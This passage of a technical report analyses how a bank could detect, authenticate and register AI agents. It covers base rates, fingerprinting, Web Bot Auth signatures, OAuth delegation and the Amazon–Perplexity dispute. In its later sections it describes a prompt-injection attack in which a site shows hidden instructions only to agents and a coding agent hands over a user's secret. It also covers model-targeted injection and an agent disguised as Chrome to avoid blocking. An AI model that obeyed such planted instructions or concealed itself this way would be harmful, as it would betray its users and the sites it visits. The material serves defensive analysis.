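= (0.99 × 0.005) / (0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995) ≈ 0.33

If 16% of the sessions came from agents, the detector would flag 158,400 agents and 8,400 people, so 95% of its flags would be right. The 0.5% and 16% shares come from Vouched, a company that sells agent checks, and give the range of agent traffic across its customers, according to Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*. Traffic isn't quite the same as sessions, and Vouched has an interest in reporting a high number. Even so, the range suggests that one company could trust the detector's flags while another using the same detector would mostly stop people.

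*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of people who run power stations and steel mills suggested that most would stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false, and the bank's detector already has a higher share of false alarms than that.

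Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate limits a detector's performance, and the bank's numbers support this. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of flags that are correct from 33.2% to 83%, while raising recall from 99% to 100% would bring it only to 33.4%.

The effect is just as strong for detectors of hijacked agents. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision of several detectors, assuming that 2% of sessions were attacks. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending only on how many of the harmless sessions closely resembled attacks. AlignmentCheck, which judges each step against the user's request, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but with Llama as its model only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5,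 32% would be correct on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

The bank also can't read the share of agents off its own alerts. Its detector flags 1.49% of sessions, three times the true share. If the bank knows the error rates, it can correct for them:

share of agents = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate) = (0.0149 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.005

But if the false positive rate is actually 1.2%, the same calculation gives 0.3% instead of 0.5%. When agents are rare, a small error in the false positive rate has a large effect on every result that depends on it.

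### When a second signal helps

Bayes' rule is easier to apply repeatedly with odds. In the example, there is 1 agent session for every 199 human ones. An agent is 99 times as likely as a person to trigger the detector (99% against 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 99. The odds that a flagged session is an agent are therefore 99 to 199, or about 1 to 2.

Now suppose the bank has a second, equally good detector whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. A second flag multiplies the odds by 99 again, to about 49 to 1, and raises the probability that the session is an agent's from 33% to 98%. The second detector flags about 4,900 of the 4,950 agents that the first one flagged, but only about 100 of the 9,950 people. If the bank requires both flags, it misses about 50 more agents.

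The calculation fails if the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes. JA3 and JA4 codes both summarise the message that opens an encrypted connection, so if an unusual browser has a suspicious JA3 code, its JA4 code will probably look suspicious too. In the extreme case, the second detector flags everyone the first one flagged, and the probability stays at 33%. If it flags half of the people the first one wrongly flagged, the probability rises only to about 50%.

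Signals that look separate can share a cause. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents tested by Kang and colleagues all identified their browser as headless Chrome and left out the Accept-Language header, and the way the browser was started may well explain both. Similarly, a person who navigates a page by keyboard produces neither mouse movement nor wheel scrolling. A bank that treated such signals as independent evidence would become almost certain that this person was an agent.

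To find out whether the two detectors make the same mistakes, the bank has to count how many of the people wrongly flagged by the first are also flagged by the second. If the first has a false positive rate of 1%, the bank would need to test about 10,000 people to collect 100 false positives. Few studies of agent detection test anywhere near that many people.

### What a perfect score proves

FP-Agent and MARK both classified every session correctly when they combined all their features, but neither test set included many human sessions. FP-Agent's had about 109, a fifth of the 546 that Wang and colleagues collected, and MARK's had 30.

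If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent human sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 109 sessions the limit is 2.7%, and for 30 it is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives nearly the same answer. The true rates may be far lower, but the tests included too few sessions to show it. If 0.5% of a bank's sessions came from agents, and a detector caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 2.7% of human sessions, about 16% of the sessions it flagged would come from agents. If it wrongly flagged 9.5% of human sessions, that share would fall to 5%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 human sessions without an error.

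Even these limits are too favorable to FP-Agent, because its 109 sessions came from at most 56 students. If a student's typing looks automated once, it will probably look automated again, so several sessions from one student aren't independent tests. With 56 independent tests, the limit would be 5.2%.

Most of those students had probably also appeared in the training data. The human sessions contained 57 different browser fingerprints, about one per student, so a classifier with access to them could have learned to recognise the students' computers. MARK's design was better because each person it was tested on was new to the classifier, but all 30 people used the same laptop, so the classifier had already seen the computer.

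A confidence limit also accounts only for chance variation in which sessions were sampled. It can't correct for testing people who differ from those the system will be used on, such as undergraduates in place of a bank's customers.

### Accuracy in the laboratory

Companies that sell detectors advertise much higher certainty. Socure, which launched a suite of agent checks this autumn, says it identified named consumer agents, such as Muse and Instinct, with 99.99% accuracy in controlled testing. The identification relied on 700 behavioural variables, according to Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses*.

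If this meant that the system also wrongly flagged only 1 person in 10,000, 98% of its flags would be right even with agents at 0.5% of sessions. But the announcement gives the accuracy for named agents without a false positive rate for people or the number of sessions in the test. To establish a rate of 1 in 10,000, Socure would need to test about 30,000 independent human sessions without a false flag. The accuracy figure also doesn't cover agents outside the named set. And accuracy alone can mislead, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate at a bank where 0.5% of sessions came from agents.

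Socure's product returns a confidence score with reasons instead of a verdict. Each customer sets its own thresholds for letting a visitor in, asking for more evidence or blocking the visitor.

Controlled tests also leave out ordinary things that resemble agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives an example from outside the web. On a real workstation, a simple rule flagged any program that kept an encrypted connection open and started a command line. It correctly flagged Claude Code, but also a popular code editor and the Windows shell, which draws the desktop. The researchers say their own detector's results also look better than they should, partly because it scanned the computer in the first few seconds after each test agent started, when the agent was easiest to detect.

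### Recognising a kind and recognising an individual

Even if the bank is certain that a visitor is Muse, it doesn't know whose copy it is. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so singling out one copy among a million takes about 20 bits (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Recognising the product provides none of those bits, since every copy is the same product.

Fingerprints also do little to distinguish copies of an agent that run in the same cloud. Wang and colleagues recorded five browser fingerprints from Manus, and one accounted for 96.6% of the runs. From their figures, a Manus session's fingerprint provides about a quarter of a bit of identifying information on average, which would leave more than 800,000 candidates out of a million. The students' fingerprints provided about 5.5 bits, close to the 5.8 needed to pick one student out of 56.

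A matching fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that the same copy of an agent made two visits. Two unrelated Manus runs would share a fingerprint about 93% of the time, so if Monday's fraud and Thursday's login both came from Manus, a match raises the odds that one copy made both visits by a factor of at most 1.07. All of these runs came from one research team, and other customers' runs may vary more. But some of the variation comes from the maker's servers or software instead of the customer. ChatGPT Agent produced seven fingerprints, and Wang and colleagues think OpenAI probably changed the product during the tests.

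People are much easier to tell apart than copies of an agent, because the copies mostly share the product's habits. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people over two years, in which a person lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session.

An agent that runs in the customer's own browser carries more identifying information, because it takes on the attributes of the customer's computer. These attributes can show that the session probably comes from the usual laptop, but not who gave the agent its instructions, because anyone using that laptop would produce the same evidence.

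### A test plan

A bank that wants to know how its detector will behave next year has to test it on things it wasn't trained on, which it can do by holding back one at a time from the training data. The table shows what earlier studies found and what they did not test.

| What to hold back | How to do it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People | Keep back every session from some people, on computers that also aren't in the training data | FP-Agent and MARK didn't do both |
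| Tasks | Train on some pages and test on others | FP-Agent's F1 from behaviour fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80 |
| Harnesses | Train on one harness and test on another | In *Known By Their Actions*, macro F1 fell from about 0.8 to between 0.10 and 0.21 |
| Versions | Train on today's releases and test on later ones | MARK had no such test |
| Agents | Leave out a whole product or model and see whether the detector marks it as unknown | In *Known By Their Actions*, the AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.84 |

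For each test, the bank should choose the alarm threshold beforehand and keep it. Abbasi and colleagues set a detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, then tested it on banking tasks whose tools it had never seen. The detector still ranked attacks above normal runs very well, with an AUROC of 0.917, but at the old threshold it caught only 34.5% of the attacks. The AUROC alone would not have revealed this drop. It is also worth changing any cue that an attacker controls, because when the researchers altered one such cue, another detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%.

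They recommend reporting precision at several plausible attack rates, such as 1% and 10%, and describing the harmless sessions behind each figure. The bank would therefore state how many of its human testers used phones, password managers or screen readers.

After these tests, the bank could run the detector on live traffic for a few weeks without blocking anyone. It could then ask the customers behind a random sample of flagged sessions whether they had used an agent. If 100 of 300 sessions turned out to involve one, the true precision would probably lie between 28% and 39%. Some customers might deny sharing their password with an assistant because the terms forbid it, so the real figure could be a little higher.

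Missed agents are harder to count, because they look like everyone else. The bank could open test accounts, send its own agents through them without telling the staff who handle alerts, and record how many the detector catches. This measures recall for products the bank knows about. It can only estimate recall for other products, using agents it left out of training.

The plan has to be repeated because agents change. It makes sense to do this whenever a major product has a new release or the bank redesigns a page.

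### People whose browsing looks automated

Some people will look like agents however large the training set is, because software such as a password manager operates the page for them. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, and a blind person may use a screen reader and keyboard without ever moving a mouse. These people differ from the students in FP-Agent on the features its classifier relied on most, paste events and mouse movements.

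An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 1% of the bank's customers use assistive technology, and the detector wrongly flags half of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall false positive rate is still about 1%, the figure the bank started with. A test on 56 randomly chosen customers would more often than not include none who use assistive technology, so the detector could pass it without an error.

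The errors also keep falling on the same people. If mistakes were random, a customer who logged in 100 times a year would expect one false alarm. A customer who uses a screen reader might get 50. Adding a second behavioural signal might not protect her, because both signals would react to the same software.

The bank therefore has to recruit such customers deliberately and report their results separately. If it tested 60 screen-reader users and flagged none, it could be fairly confident that the detector flags fewer than about 5% of this group. That is a weak guarantee, but the test would reveal a detector that flags half of them.

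### Matching the response to the evidence

How sure the bank needs to be depends on what it is going to do. Let p be the probability that the visitor is an agent the bank wants to stop, L the loss if that agent carries on, and C the cost of stopping someone the bank should have let through. Stopping the session makes sense when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (L + C)

Suppose the average loss is $60 and locking out a genuine customer costs $40 in phone calls and lost goodwill. Then the bank should block only when p is above 40%. Asking the customer to confirm the payment costs about $1, so it is worthwhile whenever p is above 1.6%.

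The p in this formula is the probability that the visitor is one the bank wants to stop, which is the probability that it is an agent only if the bank wants to stop every agent. If one agent in 20 belongs to a thief, two independent flags that make an agent 98% likely imply only a 4.9% chance of theft. That justifies the confirmation but not the block. A bank that forbids all agents would set p at 98%, but the loss from a customer's own assistant paying the electricity bill is presumably close to zero.

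A single flag that is right a third of the time is a good reason to log the session. Logging has no effect that the 9,950 wrongly flagged people would notice, and it lets the bank check later whether flagged sessions led to complaints. If the evidence is somewhat stronger, or the action riskier, the bank can limit the session, for example by letting the visitor see balances but delaying a payment to a new payee for a few hours.

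Asking for proof is often the best response. The customer approves the particular payment in the bank's app, so the bank doesn't need to decide whether software clicked the button. If all 9,950 people had to do this once, at 30 seconds each, they would lose about 83 hours in total, far less than if the bank had locked them out. The proof has to be something the agent can't supply by itself, so a code sent to an inbox that the agent can read would be useless. CAPTCHAs are also a poor choice because agents can solve them, as Wang and colleagues note, and many disabled people find them difficult.

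Blocking makes sense when the visitor fails the check, or when the evidence is about the action itself, such as 60 customers adding the same new payee in one afternoon. The bank should then give the customer a quick way to appeal to a person, because some blocks will be wrong.

### What fingerprinting costs agents and their users

A website that can recognise an agent can also attack it. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a site that shows people an ordinary page and shows agents a different one containing hostile instructions. The agent's owner never sees the second page, and neither do most security scanners. Zychlinski demonstrated this with an internal site that offered software documentation to people but asked agents for a secret stored on the user's computer. The coding tool Cursor sent the secret every time, whether it ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5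 Pro. This was a small demonstration with models that are now old, and newer ones resist planted instructions better. But the attack only required the site to detect that its visitor was an agent.

*Known By Their Actions* describes what a hostile site could do if it also knew which model an agent was using. It could choose the instructions most likely to work on that model, which would matter more as general tricks stop working. It could serve pages that make an expensive model do a lot of unnecessary reasoning at the user's expense. It could also give false information to one model only, so that anyone checking the site with another model would find nothing wrong. The Oxford researchers did not test these attacks, and the weaknesses of their classifier would hamper a hostile site too.

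But a hostile site can tolerate far more errors than a bank can. If it guesses the wrong model, its attack fails and it tries the next visitor. A fingerprint too unreliable for locking customers out may therefore be good enough for choosing which visitors to attack.

The people behind the agents also lose some privacy. Zhang and colleagues, who inferred people's likely occupations from the GPTs they used, call for regulation and for technical safeguards against such leaks. A bank's detector raises a more direct problem because, to find the agents, it has to record how everyone types and moves the mouse, which in the example means 199 human sessions for every agent session. The same kind of data can identify a person across sessions, so a bank that stores it can track its customers far more closely than it needs to. Wang and colleagues gave the students in their study a version of the website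 that hashed their internet addresses and left out scripts that collect identifying data. A bank could similarly delete the raw recording when the session ends and keep only summary features from flagged sessions.

The opposing argument is accountability. Someone harmed by an agent that never declared itself has only its traces to go on. If these point to a hosted product, its maker may have records of which customer was using it at that moment, which would supply some of what the fingerprint can't. As with scam chats, this fails if the attacker runs open software on their own machine.

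A fingerprint helps an attacker more than an investigator because it identifies the kind of agent, which is mostly what an attacker needs, while an investigator needs to identify the individual. Hostile sites can collect fingerprints whether or not banks do, so a bank that refused to use them wouldn't protect its customers' assistants. The bank still has reason to keep its results private, especially which model a customer's assistant uses, and to treat a fingerprint as a lead and not as proof against a person. Agent makers also have a legitimate reason to make their products harder to recognise, which Zychlinski recommends as a defence against hostile sites. If they do this, banks will also find honest assistants harder to recognise.

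## Letting agents prove who they are

When a maker wants websites to recognise its agent, the agent can declare itself, so the bank doesn't have to infer its identity from typing rhythms. But the bank has to judge how easily someone else could make the same declaration.

### A name, an address or a signature

The simplest way for an agent to declare itself is to put its name in the user-agent string, but anyone can copy that name. Honest makers also have a reason to leave it out, because websites use the same string to decide how to display a page, and an agent that runs on Chromium may need to present itself as Chrome. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard for agents that sign their requests, describes this problem.

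A maker can also publish the range of internet addresses its agents use. Addresses are harder to fake, because the site sends its reply to the address the request came from. But many hosted agents run on rented machines whose addresses belong to a cloud company and are hard to link to the company renting the machine. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may come with a previous owner's bad reputation. An agent in the customer's browser uses the customer's address, so its maker has no range to publish.

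With a signature, an agent can identify itself to a site it has never dealt with, without giving the site anything secret. If it used a password instead, it would need an arrangement with each site, and a leak at one would let a stranger pose as the agent at every site that held the same password.

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google are trying to standardise a system called Web Bot Auth. Suppose the assistant paying the electricity bill runs on its maker's servers. The maker first creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed place on its web domain.

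When the assistant requests a page from the bank, its software writes a short text B that lists certain parts of the request, the time of signing and an expiry time. It then calculates a signature:

s = Sign(private key, B)

The request carries the signature in one header, a list of the signed parts and times in a second, and the address of the directory in a third. The bank fetches the public key from the directory, or uses a saved copy, and rebuilds B from the request it received. It then calculates

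Verify(public key, B, s)

This succeeds only if the matching private key produced s and nobody has changed the signed parts. The bank also checks that the signature hasn't expired. Because the signed text includes the bank's domain, a signature the assistant sent to a shop won't work at the bank.

How much protection this gives depends on which parts the assistant signs.

| Part of the request | Rule in the draft | Risk if the signature leaves it out |
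|---|---|---|
| The site's domain or the page's full address | Required | Someone could reuse the signature on another site |
| Creation and expiry times | Required, with a recommended life of at most 24 hours | A copied signature would work indefinitely |
| Method and path | Recommended | Someone could reuse a signature for viewing a balance on the payment page |
| Body, such as the contents of a form | Optional | Someone could change the payee or the amount |

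The draft allows an agent to send a signature that works for any page on the bank's site for a day. Requests normally travel encrypted, so a thief would have to copy one from a log or an intermediary and also be logged in as the customer. A bank could reduce the risk further by refusing the first request for a payment and asking for a new signature that covers the request body and a single-use number.

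The bank also has to check which directory each saved key came from. Suppose a criminal publishes a key on their own domain and visits the bank, which saves the key. On the next visit, the criminal signs with the same key but names OpenAI's directory. If the bank checks only the key, it will find a match and attribute the visit to OpenAI. Meunier and Major therefore require a site to store each key with its directory's address and look up the two together.

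If someone steals the private key, the maker can remove the public key from its directory, but sites will keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their saved copies. The draft includes no faster way to cancel a stolen key.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed those parts of the request. As Meunier and Major state, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

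The signing key usually belongs to a platform, so a signature, like a fingerprint, identifies the product but not who is using it. This is partly deliberate. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let websites track that person, and suggest that keys represent a company or a role instead.

Two signatures on one request don't show permission either. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent uses a browser run by another company, and the agent and browser both sign the request. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

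A missing signature proves nothing, because people's browsers don't sign requests.

### Who signs

Cloudflare announced Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and added a category of "signed agents" to its bot directory that August. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, a signed agent generally takes its directions from an end user rather than from one company. The platform it runs on must sign its requests, Cloudflare must be able to verify them, and the agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the agents of two companies that rent out browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare planned to let its Enterprise customers write one rule for all signed agents.

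Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues documented at the end of 2025, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. More companies sign now. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reported in August 2026 that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs by default, and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. It still called the system niche on the open web. According to the security company CHEQ, Shopify adopted Web Bot Auth in May 2026, and Google began signing requests from its own bots and crawlers in June. SiliconANGLE's *Identity intelligence firm Fingerprint launches AI agent signature ecosystem for the web* (2026) reports that Manus joined a group of signed agents organised by Fingerprint, the company behind the browser library Wang and colleagues used.

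Amazon complains that Meta's Muse does not identify itself while browsing (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Agents that work inside the customer's own browser are also harder to bring into the signing system. A maker can protect a private key on its own servers, but any customer could try to extract one built into a program on their computer. This doesn't rule out local agents, since Goose is a known signer and can run locally. Still, most known signers are hosted services, and the bank needs their signatures least because they are the easiest agents to recognise from their network signals.

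The Web Bot Auth standard is unfinished. Its working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted its first document in September 2026, merging two earlier drafts, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*. That document, the draft by Meunier and Major, had not yet gone to the IETF's steering group for approval at the start of September. It expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

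The American standards institute, NIST, was at an earlier stage when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed its work in April 2026. Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus but no implementation guidance. NIST's centre for AI standards, CAISI, had begun an initiative on agent standards in February.

### Carrying proof of permission

The bank needs a delegated credential to learn what the customer allowed. This credential records whom an agent acts for and what it may do. The most common kind uses OAuth, the system behind buttons that let one app use an account in another. The customer logs in at the bank and approves a list of permissions. The bank then gives the assistant an access token, a string that the assistant sends with each request. The token can identify the customer and the assistant separately and expire after an hour.

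This solves much of the problem with a shared password. The bank could issue a token that allows one payment of up to $200 to the electricity company. A thief could do little with it, and the bank could cancel the token without changing the customer's password.

Companies are starting to give their own agents credentials like this. The software companies Okta and TrueFoundry have announced support for Cross App Access, which replaces long-lived keys with short-lived tokens tied to an employee's identity and limited to one task, according to Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls*. An employer can do this because it controls the accounts and decides which identity service to trust, whereas a bank and a stranger's assistant have no common authority to do this for them.

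OAuth permissions are also less specific than the requests users make. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth has no way to match its permissions to an agent's abilities. A customer who asks an assistant to pay a bill if it looks right can approve a payment, but the token has no field for that condition. An assistant deceived by a false invoice could pay the wrong amount with a valid token.

Sub-agents make matters worse. Suppose the assistant passes the bill to a second agent, at another company, which checks the meter reading and uses a third agent to pay. If P₀ is the set of actions the customer approved and Pₖ is what the k-th agent may do, then the permissions should only ever shrink:

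P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃

OAuth works well for one handover, from the customer to the assistant. To delegate to other agents, the assistant could pass on its own token, but those agents would then have all of its permissions and their actions would look like the assistant's. It could ask the customer to approve each new agent, but this can't keep pace with agents that work without supervision. It could also issue a narrower credential itself, but the bank would then have to check that every agent in the chain had the right to grant the permissions it passed on, and Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for doing so. Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation.

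### Why an access token stops at one service

An ordinary access token can't show that the same agent has visited several services. A bank's token means something only to the bank and the systems it trusts. If the agent also uses an airline and a pharmacy, each gives it a different token, often a random string, and replaces that token when it expires. The three companies would find no common value in their records.

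Companies also can't solve this by making the assistant use one token everywhere. In the usual form of OAuth, anyone who holds a token can use it, so the airline could use the assistant's token to log in to the bank. For the same reason, companies shouldn't exchange tokens to look for matches.

A token belongs to a registered app, but the app's identifier often differs from one service to the next, and it identifies only the product. The directory address in Web Bot Auth is the same on every site, but thousands of customers share it.

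Tokens therefore wouldn't expose an agent that spreads its requests thinly over 40 companies, because each company could count only the requests it received. To find the total, the companies would need an identifier that belongs to one agent and stays the same across services. Agent registries have been proposed as a way to supply one. The same identifier would let companies track a customer's assistant across the web, so Meunier and Major advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers.

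### Whether agents have to declare themselves

Websites can publish a file called robots.txt that asks named bots to stay away from certain pages. The request works only if bots give their names and choose to obey. In an August 2025 post, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers" to get round such instructions. Perplexity denied it, arguing that fetching a page because a user asked a question isn't crawling. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access by agents, cites Cloudflare's post.

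Publishers have strong reasons to want AI agents to identify themselves. In mid-2025, Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000, according to Cloudflare data in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). But identifying an agent doesn't ensure that it follows a site's rules. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring, found that about 15% of the page-fetching agents it identified in Europe in the first half of 2026 reached pages that sites had told them to avoid.

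Perplexity and Amazon are in dispute over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which shops in the user's own Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise such shopping, and Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon says Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

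Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that customers' credentials stay on their own devices and that easier shopping would bring Amazon more sales (statement in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025)). In court, it argued that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers.

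A district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on the route the traffic took. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and the user's computer then contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers.

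The ruling gives less protection to agents that run on their maker's servers, because those agents contact the shop directly. This gives makers a mild legal reason to build agents that run on customers' computers instead, and such agents are harder to identify and rarely sign their requests.

The court did not decide that agents may conceal themselves. It left other claims open and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In September it rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

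Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, and blocked Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. At a hearing on 20 November the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court in the case has yet finally decided whether an agent must declare itself.

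Amazon argues that apps which buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison partly holds, because a shop can't refuse or negotiate with an agent it can't recognise. But a delivery app is a business placing orders with another business, while Comet's assistant works in the customer's own account, more like a password manager that fills in the login form. Amazon also sells its own shopping assistants, so it has a commercial reason to keep others out.

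Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if websites could enforce any barrier they wrote into their terms, people could get into legal trouble through ordinary browsing. But he also says that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and that a site needs some power to refuse visitors to fend off attacks.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating disclosure and refusal as one question. A law could require agents to identify themselves and also limit the grounds on which a shop may turn them away. Without such limits, Perplexity had little to gain from identifying its agent to Amazon, which could then block it.

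### Rewarding agents that sign

Sites can encourage agents to declare themselves by offering signed agents something in return. Shopify, for example, gives authenticated bots and agents higher rate limits and lets them take certain actions. A bank might let a signed agent read balances without extra checks.

This would also help the bank deal with agents that don't sign. In the earlier example, a session flagged by both detectors had a 4.9% chance of belonging to a thief. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 agents sign, so the bank no longer needs to run the detectors on them, and the 1,000 that don't sign include all 250 belonging to thieves. Both detectors would still flag about 980 of the unsigned agents and 100 people, and 245 of these sessions, or 23%, would belong to thieves. That is still too low to justify locking customers out under the costs assumed earlier, but each investigation would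 be far more likely to find a thief.

The calculation assumes that no thief uses a signed agent. A phisher with a stolen password could use one through a ChatGPT subscription, so the bank should still ask for the customer's approval before a signed agent moves money. The platform's signature would at least show which company to ask for records.

The main objection to rewards is that they give power to whoever decides which signatures count. Anyone with a web domain can publish a key without asking permission, but a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain gives a site no reason to trust the agent. Most sites will probably rely on a list kept by a company such as Cloudflare rather than assess hundreds of agents themselves. Cloudflare already helps write the standard, checks signatures for its customers and decides which agents meet its policy. OpenAI can easily apply to every important list,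 but a student who builds an agent for a blind relative may not know the lists exist.

Rewarding agents for signing their requests can also end up penalizing visitors who don't sign. Meunier and Major write that their draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. But if signed agents pass freely, site operators may feel safer making checks stricter for everyone else, including screen-reader users whose browsing looks automated and who have no signature to offer.

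In the Perplexity case, the appeals court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". A private list that excluded small agent makers could have the same effect without review by a judge.

These objections apply mostly to rewards that depend on a central list. A site can also keep its own record of each signing address, giving new agents the same limits as unsigned visitors and relaxing them as the agents behave well. A small maker can then earn access without anyone's approval, but has to do so again at every site. An agent with a bad record can start over by publishing a new key at a new address, which the draft does nothing to prevent.

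## Building a registry that works across organisations

A registry is a directory for looking up agents. Anyone can publish a signing key, but a registry could require proof of who runs an agent before listing it. It could also give the agent a single identifier to use with every service it visits.

### What a record would hold

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID would contain a unique identifier and links to information about the instance, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to that aircraft's maintenance history. The paper suggests starting with a description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

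Later designs add fields for the operator, the software version and the current status. Combined, a record for the assistant that pays the electricity bill might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Product 12, instance 80431 | Every service the agent visits |
| Operator | The assistant's maker and its contact for complaints | A service that wants the agent stopped |
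| Version | 1.4.2 | Auditors and investigators |
| Principal | The customer's name, normally hidden | Police or a court |
| Related agents | The sub-agent that checks the meter reading | Investigators |
| Incidents and certificates | Two complaints, one security audit | Services deciding what to allow |
| Status | Active | Every service the agent visits |

### The case for agent IDs

Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that makes recommendations for its user, then malfunctions and starts spamming forums and sending faulty requests to other services. Each service can block the agent's access key, but the agent can continue elsewhere. If the agent presented the same ID everywhere, the company running it would receive several reports about one instance and could shut it down.

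In another scenario from Chan and colleagues, a scammer's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has them phone victims. The phone company stores each caller's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could trace internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also use a company that issues no IDs, unless the phone company refused to connect agents without them.

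An ID would also let a service act against one agent without affecting the others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the process number that lets an operating system stop one program and leave the rest running. If 5,000 people use the same assistant and one copy malfunctions, a bank that can recognise only the product has to block all 5,000 copies or none.

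The 2024 paper describes several weaknesses of the idea. If criminals could copy IDs, investigators might accuse innocent people, so an ID shouldn't be the only evidence against anyone. Users could lend their IDs or use them to buy things for other people, as some adults buy alcohol for minors. The information behind an ID can also be wrong or out of date. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original documentation.

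Chan and colleagues therefore recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and wanted services to stay open to agents without them. They add in the 2025 paper that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. The first registrations are therefore hard to justify, because operators bear the cost before many services check IDs.

### Looking up one agent

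The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a design for such lookups. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, modelled it on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into internet addresses. They gave each agent a six-part name that included its provider and main ability. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, shortened the name to a version number and a domain, such as version 1.4.2 at travel.example.com.

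To register an agent, the operator proves to a registration authority that it controls the domain. The authority issues a certificate for that version of the agent and records the registration in a public log.

Suppose a company's payment agent has instructions to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. Its software can check the invoicing agent as follows:

1. It looks up the supplier's domain in DNS, which tells it how to reach the agent and where to find the agent's entry in the log.
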